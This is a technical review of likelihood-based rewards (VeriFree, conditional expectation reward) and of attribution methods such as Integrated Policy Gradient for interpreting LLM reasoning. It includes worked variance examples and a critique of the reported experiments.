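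VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains models this way. The model samples a reasoning trace z and stops where the answer would begin. The training program then appends the reference answer y* and runs the network once over the combined text. The reward is the probability of the reference answer given the question and the reasoning,

r(z) = p(y* | z),

where the question is left out of the notation. If the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the reward is their product, 0.684. No program has to extract an answer or compare it with anything.

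A tokenizer may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with whatever comes next, so the same text can become different tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the reasoning one character before the end of the tag. Training was unstable when they split the text after the full tag instead.

### A reasoning term and an answer term

The average reward is a sum over all possible traces,

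J = Σ p(z) r(z).

A change in a weight or activation h can affect both factors, because it can change which reasoning the model writes and how likely the answer is after that reasoning. The product rule gives

dJ/dh = Σ r(z) ∂p(z)/∂h + Σ p(z) ∂r(z)/∂h.

The second sum is already an average over sampled traces. The first becomes one after replacing ∂p(z)/∂h with p(z) × ∂log p(z)/∂h, as in the score-function estimator. The result is

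dJ/dh = E[r(z) × ∂log p(z)/∂h + ∂r(z)/∂h].

The first part, the reasoning term, is still a score-function term, with a probability in place of the verdict, and it uses r(z) only as a number. The second part, the answer term, is an ordinary gradient. Its backward pass runs from the probability of the reference answer through attention to the hidden states of the reasoning, while the reasoning tokens stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues write the answer term in the equivalent form r(z) × ∂log p(y* | z)/∂h, which resembles supervised training on the reference answer, with more weight on traces that make the answer likely.

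VeriFree uses the average reward of the other traces for the same question as a baseline, which it subtracts from the reward in the reasoning term only. Subtracting it in the answer term would bias the gradient. The model did not sample the reference answer, so the gradient of that answer's log-probability need not average zero.

### The same slope with less noise

If exactly one string y* is correct, the verifier returns 1 only when the model writes y*. The average verdict after a given trace z is then p(y* | z), which is the VeriFree reward, so the two objectives are equal and have the same gradient.

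The estimates differ in variance. For estimates without a reward baseline, Zhou and colleagues prove that

variance with verdicts = variance with probabilities + average variance from sampling the answer.

The last quantity cannot be negative, so using the probability never makes the estimate noisier.

In the two-method example, the method stands for the reasoning, and 0.9 and 0.2 are the probabilities of a right answer. The activation h affects only the choice of method, so the answer term is zero. At h = 0, a single run gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with method A and 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 with method B. The average is still 0.175, but using the probability instead of the verdict lowers the variance from 0.1069 to 0.0756. If we also subtract the average reward of 0.55, both methods give exactly 0.175, so the variance is 0, compared with 0.0313 with the verdict.

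The zero variance is specific to this example. With only two methods, some constant always makes the two estimates equal, and the average reward is that constant at h = 0 but not at h = 2, where the variance is 0.0298, compared with 0.0458 for verdicts. Choices that don't affect the answer also add noise. With the 100 irrelevant choices of wording, the variance at h = 0 is 3.06, compared with 6.22 for verdicts, so a researcher would need about 10,000 runs instead of 20,300. VeriFree removes the randomness of the answer, but the reasoning term still gives every reasoning token the same reward.

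### When "1/2" and "0.5" are both correct

The two objectives separate when a verifier accepts more than one string. Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and the verifier also accepts "0.5".

| | Probability of "1/2" | Probability of "0.5" | Average verdict | VeriFree reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second trace | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Both traces lead to a right answer 90% of the time, but the first earns three times the reward. An attribution based on this reward would credit a component that turns decimals into fractions, even though the component doesn't affect correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe the trade as accepting the false rejections of exact matching to avoid the false acceptances of model-based verifiers.

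Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable strings would restore the equality. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this by sampling answers to 12,000 maths problems from a stronger model and collecting the correct ones with a rule-based verifier. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with these extra answers improved its scores only slightly, and this version of the method still needs a verifier to build the list of answers. For programs and formal proofs, where very many different texts can pass the check, nobody could write a complete list.

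An effect that is small in training may be larger in attribution. During training, a model can learn to write answers in the dataset's format, which reduces the mismatch. In attribution, the model's weights are fixed, so any preference for decimals remains.

### Scores against verifier-based training

Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. They sampled eight reasoning traces per question. For comparison, they trained the same models with Dr. GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, a language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent. The reward in the comparison runs also penalized bad formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the verdict.

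| Test and training method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, verifier | 47.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | 46.9% | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| SuperGPQA, verifier | 24.5% | 34.3% | 37.1% |
| SuperGPQA, VeriFree | 24.8% | 35.1% | 38.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond, verifier | 36.4% | 44.4% | 43.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, VeriFree | 30.3% | 42.4% | 44.4% |

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA each cover many academic subjects with thousands of questions, and VeriFree is level or slightly ahead on both. GPQA-Diamond is a much smaller set of graduate-level questions, and its results are less stable. In a separate evaluation of the 8B models, VeriFree was 7.6 points ahead with an 8,000-token limit and 1.0 point behind with a 32,000-token limit. All three tests are multiple choice, so they can't measure how the method handles answers with several correct forms.

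The maths results were mixed. On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 87.5% with VeriFree and 72.5% with the verifier, but on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 8B model scored 30.5% with VeriFree and 39.0% with the verifier. When the 4B model trained on maths problems alone, VeriFree roughly matched rule-based verification on MATH-500, with 84.6% against 83.8%.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*. They trained Qwen3 base models with several rewards and averaged the models' accuracy over six tests.

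| Reward | 4B, general data | 8B, general data | 4B, maths data | 8B, maths data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| Rules | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Model-based verifier | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Conditional expectation reward | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |

VeriFree scored lower than both the rules and the model-based verifier in every column. Its scores also differed from those of exact match by up to 5 points, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, although the two methods have the same average gradient in theory. The objective therefore cannot explain the differences, so they must come from gradient noise, implementation details or chance. The same factors could explain why the two papers disagree about verifiers.

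Xiao and colleagues designed the conditional expectation reward for answers that can be written in several forms. It averages the probability of the reference answer over a group of traces, giving more weight to traces that are likely to lead to the answer the model wrote. If the reference answer is "No", a full sentence with the same meaning can therefore earn a reward, but so can a wrong answer. For a question whose answer was 14, the reward was 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost zero for 94. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward still equals the probability of writing the exact reference string. The method therefore spreads the same total over more answers, without adding the probability of the other correct forms.

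### Probability or log-probability

The probability of an exact string shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.00003, which provides almost no training signal. RLPR addresses this by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on general questions in which this average scored a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for rules.

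Another remedy is to use the logarithm of the probability as the reward. The gradient becomes

E[log p(y* | z) × ∂log p(z)/∂h + ∂log p(y* | z)/∂h].

In the log-probability version, the answer term has the same weight after every trace, however bad the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that arrives at 7 apples when the right answer is 6. VeriFree gives such a trace little weight, but the log-probability version still pushes the model to write 6 after it. They suspect that this teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning.

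As with single tokens, probability and log-probability can rank components differently. An attribution of log-probability can give most of the credit to components that slightly raise the known answer's probability on traces where it remains close to zero.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models and two sets of maths problems with short answers. With greedy decoding, the probability reward beat the verdict in all four combinations of model and problem set, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, which agrees with the original VeriFree results. The log-probability reward won three of the four. When the models sampled their answers, those trained on log-probability scored 7 to 13 points below those trained on verdicts, while those trained on probability stayed within about 2 points. The logarithm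 heavily penalises a confident mistake, so the models trained on log-probability presumably learned to spread their probability over several plausible answers.

On written proofs, the probability reward did not improve the models. The log-probability reward improved their predictions of the reference proofs, but the reasoning almost disappeared. In the Llama model, its average length fell from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The model then predicted proofs about as well as one trained directly on them without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the original model tended to give the reference answer a higher log-probability after shorter reasoning, which would explain why training initially shortened the reasoning. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that apparent gains from these rewards may partly reflect shorter traces instead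 of better reasoning.

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, also compared log-probability with a plain verdict. Average accuracy on maths and science tests was 31.5% with either reward, while on general tests it was 36.4% with log-probability and 34.6% with the verdict. Their program treats the reward as a constant, so no gradient flows through the probability of the reference answer. Xiao and colleagues also hold their reward constant. *DARL* (2026), which extends such rewards to encourage varied answers, describes the signal as "dense and differentiable", but a training method can benefit from the graded reward without using its derivative.

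### How much credit the answer term can assign

For a single finished trace, r(z) is a smooth function of the activations in an ordinary network without expert routing, so a researcher can apply integrated gradients to it. The scores will add up to the change in the probability of the reference answer. This gets around the verdict's lack of a derivative, but the attribution still treats the reasoning tokens as fixed.

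That limits what the scores can explain. If a trace for the earlier sum already contains 79.637, the model only has to copy it into the box. If the only alternative is one wrong answer, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999 or 0.001. The answer term is therefore small whenever the reasoning has settled the answer, rightly or wrongly.

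A component that helped with an earlier step gets credit mainly through the reasoning term, which still takes many sampled traces to estimate. In a short task where the model answers almost at once, the answer term may provide most of the signal, and VeriFree is then similar to the single-token methods.

### A differentiable judge

A neural reward model can score any text, so it needs no reference string or list of equivalent answers. It is also differentiable, so a backward pass from its score reaches its own hidden states and the embeddings of its input text.

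The derivatives stop there because the model under study sampled that text. Unless an engineer replaces the tokens with continuous mixtures, credit can reach that model only through the score-function estimator. A researcher can, however, directly identify which parts of the reward model produced the score.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested a simple way of doing this on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A typical reward model multiplies its final hidden state by a fixed list of weights, w, to get a single score. Like a logit, this score splits into one contribution per attention or feed-forward block, apart from a rescaling step:

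contribution of a block = w · (output of the block).

The blocks' contributions, together with that of the input embedding and a constant, add up to the score. The method is a linear projection and does not compute a gradient through the network. It counts what a block adds directly to the final hidden state, but not how later blocks use its output.

Nadaf compared the contributions with activation patching. Each patch replaced one block's activations on a preferred response with its activations on a rejected response to the same prompt, and measured the change in score. Over the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between contributions and patching effects averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. A value close to 1 would mean that blocks with large contributions also had large patching effects.

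In one comparison on Skywork, the last three feed-forward blocks made the three largest contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 units of reward, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two feed-forward blocks had the largest effects, at 30.3 and 11.5 units. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can compensate for a late block but not for an early one. The projection would also miss most of an early block's influence, because that influence passes through every later layer.

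The result shows that scores can add up correctly without identifying the components that matter causally, but it rests on very little data. Nadaf used one pair of responses for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety) in each model. Also, ArmoRM combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so projecting onto a single direction only approximates its output.

The patches may be unreliable. On Skywork, the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness set differed by 6.4 on average, yet patching a single block changed the score by 30.3. An effect that large suggests the patch disrupted the model's processing of the text, rather than only transferring what made the rejected response worse.

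## Policy gradients taken with respect to activations: the method

A component that helps with an early step of a solution contributes to a correct answer by changing what the model writes afterward. Researchers can measure this effect with the score-function estimator that GRPO uses, taking derivatives with respect to activations rather than weights. By early 2026 there were two versions of this method, both of which add integrated gradients so that the scores describe the whole change from a reference activation to the actual one.

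### Masks on the edges of a circuit

Adrià Garriga-Alonso proposed one version of this method in *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, posted on the Alignment Forum sometime between May 2025 and early February 2026.

Circuit discovery treats a network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and an edge carries one component's output to the input of a later one. A circuit is the set of edges responsible for some behaviour. The proposal gives each edge a mask z:

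value on the edge = z × (clean value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value).

At z = 1 the edge works normally. At z = 0 it carries the value it would have on a corrupted prompt. The method of Hanna and colleagues moves every mask from 0 to 1 together and averages the slope of a loss along the way, but it applies to a single forward pass. Garriga-Alonso replaces that loss with an average over generated text,

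L(z) = E[D],

where the masked model writes the text and D is a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The masked model has to write one token at a time. The program corrupts the text so far, runs the network on both the original and the corrupted text, mixes the edge values according to the masks and samples the next token. Then it corrupts the longer text and repeats. The score-function estimator gives the slope for edge j:

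∂L/∂zⱼ = E[D × Σₜ ∂log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; z)/∂zⱼ].

The edge's attribution is the average of this slope over z = 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. The masks can also apply to neurons or sparse-autoencoder features, and using a separate mask for each position would show where a component matters.

The formula is complete if D depends only on the text, as a verdict does. But the post also allows a D that compares the masked model's output probabilities with the full model's. Such a D changes with z even when the text stays the same, so the slope has a second term, E[∂D/∂zⱼ], which the post omits. This term corresponds to VeriFree's answer term.

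On the name task, a program can corrupt the text by swapping John and Mary. But there is no obvious way to corrupt a line of arithmetic that the model has just written, and a corrupted line may no longer match the original token for token. Using zero or a mean activation in place of the corrupted value would avoid these problems.

Garriga-Alonso had not implemented the method, explaining in the post that vLLM, a fast text-generation program, cannot mix original and corrupted inputs, and that the time Hugging Face's library takes to sample text grows with the square of the text's length.

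### Could long reasoning be too sensitive?

A commenter found the proposal fairly persuasive but worried about "butterfly effects". If a tiny change early in a long solution can alter everything after it, the gradient may predict little about what a real intervention would do.

According to the reply in the thread, there is no good way to estimate the average if the process is truly chaotic. But neurons may have fairly regular effects even though the gradient estimate is erratic. In that case, generating many solutions with and without a given neuron could give a less noisy estimate.

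The first part is overstated. A hundred runs are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 5 percentage points, however sensitive each run is. In the two-method example, the average changes smoothly even though each run changes only in jumps.

Noise is the more serious problem. With 100 irrelevant choices of wording, the score-function estimator needed about 20,300 runs to reduce its standard error to a tenth of the slope at h = 0. Comparing runs at h = 0 with runs at h = 2 measures the difference in success to the same relative precision with about 1,120 runs in total, regardless of the wording. But that comparison tests only one component, while the 20,300 runs can be used for every component at once.

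### Integrated Policy Gradient, step by step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a similar idea into practice in *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, later retitled *From Outcome to Representation*. Their method, IPG, works on the hidden state of one layer and scores either that layer's neurons or its sparse-autoencoder features.

The researcher first chooses a signal J, a number computed from the finished solution. To study correctness, the researcher sets J to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or to the score a neural reward model gives the solution. J could also be the number of tokens, or a count of words and phrases such as "wait" and "double check".

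The model then writes a group of 3 or 5 solutions to each question. IPG standardises the group's signals as GRPO does, which gives every token of a solution the same advantage A.

Next comes the path. Li and colleagues use a reference activation of zero and 10 steps, so they multiply the hidden state by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At each step they differentiate the log-probability of the token the model wrote. The score of component i for one question is

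IPGᵢ = Σₜ (hₜᵢ − h′ₜᵢ) × ∫₀¹ E[A × ∂log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; h(α))/∂hₜᵢ] dα,

where hₜᵢ is the component's activation at token t, h′ₜᵢ is its reference activation and h(α) = h′ₜ + α(hₜ − h′ₜ) is the hidden state at a point on the path.

As an illustration, suppose the verifier accepts one solution out of three. The advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Suppose also that integrating along the path credits a neuron with raising the log-probability of the accepted solution by 0.6 and of one rejected solution by 0.2, and with lowering that of the other by 0.1. The neuron's score is

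(1.41 × 0.6 − 0.71 × 0.2 + 0.71 × 0.1) / 3 = 0.26.

A high score therefore goes to a component that makes accepted solutions more probable than rejected ones.

Li and colleagues average each component's score over a set of questions and select the components with the highest averages. In some examples they select the top 5% of neurons, and in others a single neuron or feature. They leave components with large negative averages unchanged, although weakening them might also help the model.

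The last step is an intervention in which the program multiplies the selected activations by a factor γ at every token while the model writes a new solution. A value above 1, such as 1.1, strengthens the components, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens them. For features, the program encodes the hidden state with the autoencoder, rescales the selected features and decodes the result. It then adds back the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so that only the selected features change. The autoencoder for the smaller model has 24,576 features but keeps only 32 active at each token. The others are already at the reference activation of zero, so they receive no credit at that token.

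Weakening a component moves it back along the path that IPG measured, but strengthening it moves it past the end of that path. In the two-method example, multiplying h = 2 by 1.1 raises success by 0.014. The slope at h = 2 predicts a rise of 0.015, while a tenth of the change between h = 0 and h = 2 would predict 0.027. The integrated score therefore better predicts the effect of removing this activation, while the plain gradient better predicts the effect of strengthening it slightly.

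### Why the scores should add up

Completeness fails for a single verdict, but the average verdict has no jumps. Li and colleagues define J(α) as the average signal when the model writes its solutions with the hidden state h(α). If J(α) is smooth, completeness holds for it as for any other smooth score:

J(1) − J(0) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂J/∂hᵢ dα.

The score-function estimator gives ∂J/∂hᵢ at each point on the path. Li and colleagues conclude that the IPG scores sum to the difference in average signal between the original model and the model at its reference activations.

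With a reference of zero and a yes-or-no verdict, a complete set of scores would add up to roughly the model's normal success rate. If a layer's hidden state is zero at every position, the layers above receive the same input whatever the question was, so the model will almost never answer correctly and J(0) is close to 0.

### The proof and the formula use different samples

In the proof, the solutions come from the model with hidden state h(α), so each point on the path has its own solutions. The main formula instead averages over solutions from the original model. In the version with GRPO advantages, the solutions don't depend on α either, and the pseudocode extracts the hidden states once per question. These two formulas and the pseudocode suggest that Li and colleagues generated one group of solutions and reused it at all ten points. Only their code could settle this, and they promise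 to release it when the paper is accepted.

The two-method example, which is not in the paper, shows how much the choice can matter. Let h go from a reference of 0 to an actual value of 2. Average success rises from 0.550 to 0.817, so a complete attribution must give h a score of 0.267. These are the scores with very large groups and a very fine path:

| Advantage | New samples at every path point | Samples from h = 2 only |
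|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 0.267 | 0.415 |
| Verdict minus the mean | 0.267 | 0.147 |
| Verdict minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | 0.585 | 0.380 |

The figure of 0.415 comes from the log-probabilities. When the samples stay the same, integrating the score along the path gives the change in each method's log-probability. For method A this is log(0.881/0.5) = 0.566, and for method B it is log(0.119/0.5) = −1.434. At h = 2 the model chooses A with probability 0.881 and then succeeds 90% of the time, and it chooses B with probability 0.119 and succeeds 20% of the time. The average is

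0.881 × 0.9 × 0.566 − 0.119 × 0.2 × 1.434 = 0.415.

Subtracting a reward baseline changes the average here. The usual proof that a baseline leaves the average unchanged, which Li and colleagues repeat, relies on the score averaging zero, and that is true only when the samples come from the same distribution that the researcher differentiates. Here the integrated score averages 0.328, so subtracting the mean verdict of 0.817 lowers the result by 0.817 × 0.328 = 0.268, to 0.147. Any other constant would give a different result.

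The value 0.147 is also exactly the slope at h = 2 multiplied by the activation, 0.0735 × 2. Integrating along the path makes no difference because the log-odds of the two methods change linearly with h, so the weakness that integrated gradients was supposed to fix returns. If another activation controls the same kind of choice on a different question and is at h = 5, the true change is 0.345, but with reused samples and the mean subtracted its score is 0.023, far below the 0.147 of the less important activation.

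Real networks are less simple, since log-probabilities do not change linearly with a hidden state, and averaging over the path can therefore still alter the ranking. For a whole solution with fixed tokens, the scores add up to

E[A × (log p(solution; actual activations) − log p(solution; reference activations))],

provided that the derivatives include every route from the layer to the tokens. This is a fixed-token score weighted by the advantage. It tells a researcher which components favour the accepted solutions over the rejected ones, among the solutions that the intact model writes. A good ranking could come out of that, but a component's score is not its share of the success rate.

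### Correcting the samples

The standard correction in reinforcement learning for samples from the wrong policy is importance sampling. *off policy rl* (2025), an online explanation, describes how it multiplies each trajectory's contribution by the trajectory's probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. At h = 0 in the example, runs with method A would get a weight of 0.5/0.881 = 0.57 and runs with method B a weight of 0.5/0.119 = 4.19, which would make the estimate unbiased.

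According to the explanation, the variance becomes extremely high as the two policies diverge. A solution's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small differences compound over a long solution. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more probable at the path point than in the original model, the weight is 131. If each is 5% less probable, the weight is 0.006. A few solutions would then determine most of the average, especially near a hidden state of zero, where the policy is about as far from the original as it could be.

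Writing new solutions at each point avoids the weights but requires ten times as much generation. For 100 questions in groups of five, the model would write 5,000 solutions instead of 500. Many of those would give no gradient, because when the hidden state is close to zero, every answer is likely to be wrong and the verdicts in a group agree. If the success rate rose from almost nothing to 80% between two neighbouring points on the path, ten steps could miss most of the change.

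### Activations that belong to one solution

The formula puts the factor hₜᵢ − h′ₜᵢ outside the average over solutions, but it has to go inside because hₜᵢ is the activation at token t of one particular solution. Another solution has different text at that position and so a different activation, and a shorter one may have no token t.

A mask makes this precise. Multiply component i's activation by mᵢ at every token, whatever the solution, and treat mᵢ as the parameter. The slope is

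∂J/∂mᵢ = E[A × Σₜ hₜᵢ × ∂log p(solution; m)/∂(mᵢhₜᵢ)].

When all the masks move from 0 to 1 together and the model writes new solutions at each point, the scores add up to the change in average success. This procedure is Garriga-Alonso's method with masks on the components of one layer and zero as the corrupted value.

The sum over tokens in the IPG formula also leaves out a neuron's effect on later tokens. The formula treats the log-probability of token t as depending only on the hidden state at token t, but that hidden state also affects later tokens through the attention heads in higher layers. Suppose a neuron marks the number −661.119 as negative while the model writes it, and the sign matters later, when the model adds 740.756. If the neuron's slope is 0.1 for the next token and 0.9 for the later digits, the formula as written includes only the 0.1.

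Software may well count both, since an ordinary backward pass does so unless a programmer excludes the later tokens. Without the code, we can't tell which derivatives Li and colleagues used. The omission should also matter less near the top of the network, where few layers of attention remain. Li and colleagues intervene on layers 20 to 26 of a 28-layer Qwen model and layers 22 to 28 of a 32-layer Llama model.

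### Standardised advantages and small groups

GRPO's advantages change the scale of the scores even when the samples are right. In the two-method example, dividing by the standard deviation at each point raises the total from 0.267 to 0.585. Without that division, subtracting the group mean lowers the total to 0.213 with groups of five and 0.178 with groups of three.

Standardising gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, which can also change the ranking. A component that helps on those questions can rank above one that adds more to overall accuracy.

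Groups in which all verdicts agree contribute nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the smaller of the two main models, solves 82.41% of the GSM8K school maths problems. If it had that chance on every question, the share of groups of five without a signal would be

0.8241⁵ + 0.1759⁵ = 0.38,

and the share for groups of three would be 0.57. These are minimum values for a model with that average success rate, because differences in difficulty always raise the share of unanimous groups. They are also approximate, since Li and colleagues measured the 82.41% with greedy decoding and not with the sampling they used for attribution.

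The questions clearly differ in difficulty. If the model had an 82% chance of answering each one correctly, at least one of eight sampled answers would be right on practically every question. When Li and colleagues sampled from the model, that happened on only 93.8% of the questions. If the model never solved the remaining 6% and solved all the others equally often, 55% of the groups of five answers would carry no signal.

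On AIME 2024, where the same model solves 10% of the problems, the minimum is 59% for groups of five. This difficulty is specific to yes-or-no verdicts. A reward model gives almost every solution a slightly different score, so nearly every group has a signal.

### The effect of the sampling settings

Li and colleagues list a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.8 for IPG. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.8 and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 0.8 or more, the model always chooses it.

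At h = 2 in the two-method example, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of method A from 0.881 to 0.966. Top-p sampling then removes method B, so every solution in the group uses A, and the differences between their verdicts don't depend on the choice of method. With reused samples and the mean subtracted, the average score of h is zero, even though h is the only reason the model prefers the better method.

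New samples along the path would recover part of the effect. Under these settings, average success rises smoothly from 0.55 at h = 0 to 0.76 at about h = 0.83. At that point, method B drops out of the permitted set and success jumps to 0.9. The score-function estimator captures the rise of 0.21 but misses the jump of 0.14, just as integrated gradients misses a switch between experts. Sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 would remove the jump, but the model would then make more mistakes than the one Li and colleagues test, which mostly uses greedy decoding.

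## Integrated Policy Gradient: what the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested IPG mainly on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They changed the components that IPG ranked highest and counted how many answers were still right. They usually took the score of a neural reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, as their signal for accuracy, and used a verifier's verdict only in a side comparison. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique.

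### Removing the top features

The Qwen model correctly answers 63.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When Li and colleagues set IPG's top sparse-autoencoder features to zero, accuracy fell to 28.8%. Setting random features to zero reduced it only to 59.8%. Scores on a task that needs no reasoning hardly changed, so the model could still produce sensible text.

A gap of 155 questions is far too large to be chance, and it is the best evidence for the method. But random features are an easy control to beat. Only 32 of the 24,576 features are active at each token, so a random set of 100 would include an active feature at roughly one token in eight, while IPG's top features must all be active somewhere in the solutions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how often the features are active. A harder test would be to remove features that are as active in maths solutions as IPG's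 top features but have low IPG scores.

If a feature helps the model put its answer in a box, then without that feature the parser might find no answer and the verifier would reject correct reasoning. The non-reasoning task doesn't rule this out, because a feature that is active only in mathematical text cannot affect other text.

One printed example does show a real mathematical mistake. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to keep, and each year it grows seven lemons that sell for $1.50 each. The question asks how many years it takes to start earning money. The unmodified model answered 12, but after 12 years the tree has only broken even. With IPG's top neurons strengthened, the model correctly answered 13. With the same neurons suppressed, it subtracted the yearly cost twice and answered 20.

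An earlier version of the paper included more removal tests, and some of their results are hard to believe. On GSM8K, where the model normally scores 82.4%, removing the top 40 neurons gave 82.2%, removing the top 50 gave 10.7%, and removing the top 60 gave 81.2%. The top 60 include the top 50, so removing ten more neurons would have to repair nearly all the damage. This could happen if some neurons cancel each other out, but a mistake or an unreported change of settings seems more likely. The current version keeps the amplification results from the same table but omits the removal results.

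### Agreement with direct ablation

To check IPG's ranking without relying on its own interventions, Li and colleagues built a reference set by direct ablation. They set components to zero and selected those whose removal did the most harm. They then compared this set with the components that each attribution method ranked highest.

| Method | Overlap with the reference set |
|---|---|
| IPG | 0.305 |
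| Integrated gradients | 0.091 |
| Random choice | 0.064 |

IPG's overlap was almost five times that of random choice, while integrated gradients did little better than chance. On a model that writes longer solutions, IPG's overlap was 0.246. The result matters because it doesn't depend on finding a good amplification factor and the reference comes from actual changes to the model.

An overlap of 0.305 is still far from complete agreement. If the two sets are the same size, they share fewer than half their components, whether overlap is measured by Dice or Jaccard similarity, the two usual choices. The reference set also contains errors, because many components probably have small effects, and a limited number of questions cannot rank small effects reliably. Two reference sets built from different questions would therefore disagree to some extent, which limits the overlap any method could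 be expected to reach.

The choice of reference also depends on the kind of ablation. *FlyHack* (2026) used a model of the fruit fly's visual system to compare attribution scores with the measured effects of setting single connections to zero, to an average value, or to their value on a different input. The rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.777 when integrated gradients and the intervention both used zero. Scores agreed less well with effects when the reference and the intervention did not match, and *FlyHack* concludes that the sizes of the scores are meaningful only for the intervention they were built for. IPG also uses a reference activation of zero, so ablation to zero is a fair test of it. But its scores may not agree as well with the effects of replacing a component with its average or making it stronger.

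### Small gains from amplification

Multiplying the top components' activations by a factor above 1 raised the Qwen model's GSM8K accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6% and the Llama model's from 85.9% to 87.4%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the Qwen model got a net 29 more right. That gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if fewer than about 219 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

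This calculation assumes that the settings were fixed in advance. Across their experiments, Li and colleagues intervened at layers including 20, 22 and 24. Their printed examples used a factor of 1.1 for the top 5% of neurons and 1.8 for a single feature. If a researcher tries several settings on the test questions and keeps the best, even a useless intervention will tend to show a gain. For instance, if seven settings each shift accuracy at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best will be about 0.7 points above zero on average. Comparing the intervention with a random control is therefore fair only if the control gets the same number of tries.

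Amplification also barely separates good attributions from bad ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the reference activation of zero with random noise, which should make the path meaningless, amplification still gave 84.0% accuracy, only eight questions fewer than with zero. Suppressing the top neurons separated the two references much more clearly, cutting accuracy to 10.7% with zero but only to 78.2% with noise.

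Varying the number of questions used for attribution produced the same pattern. Amplifying neurons chosen from a single question gave 82.8% accuracy, and amplifying those chosen from 500 questions gave 83.6%, a difference of ten right answers. In the earlier version's removal tests, removing neurons chosen from one question lowered accuracy only to 82.0%, while removing those chosen from 20 questions lowered it to 6.5%. These figures come from the same set of tests as the odd result with 40, 50 and 60 neurons, so they need repeating, but they suggest that a small gain in accuracy is a poor way to judge an attribution method.

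The unmodified model's low scores are another reason for caution. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated many small reasoning models under common conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The Qwen model scored 74.7% on MATH-500, almost 12 points more than the 63.0% Li and colleagues reported before amplification and well above the 65.8% they reported after it. Amplification could produce a gain of this size by making the model format its answers more reliably or finish them sooner, without improving its mathematics.

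The same doubt applies to a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Amplifying the neurons IPG identified raised its accuracy from 73.6% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and from 27.3% to 34.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each GPQA-Diamond question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that Zhou and colleagues trained with VeriFree scored 44%, so a 14-billion-parameter model that scores 27% is probably losing marks for some reason other than lack of knowledge.

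### AIME and random neurons

Some of the largest gains were on AIME 2024, but it has only 30 problems. The Qwen model solved three of them, or 10.0%. With IPG's neurons amplified at layer 24, it solved six, or 20.0%. Amplifying random neurons in the main experiment raised the score to 16.7%, or five problems, one fewer than with IPG's neurons.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on AIME 2024 with 20 random seeds, changing nothing else, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in their scores. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. They measured this Qwen model's normal score at 12.0%. If every problem had a 12% chance of being solved, the model would solve six or more about 14% of the time. The actual figure is somewhat lower because problems differ in difficulty.

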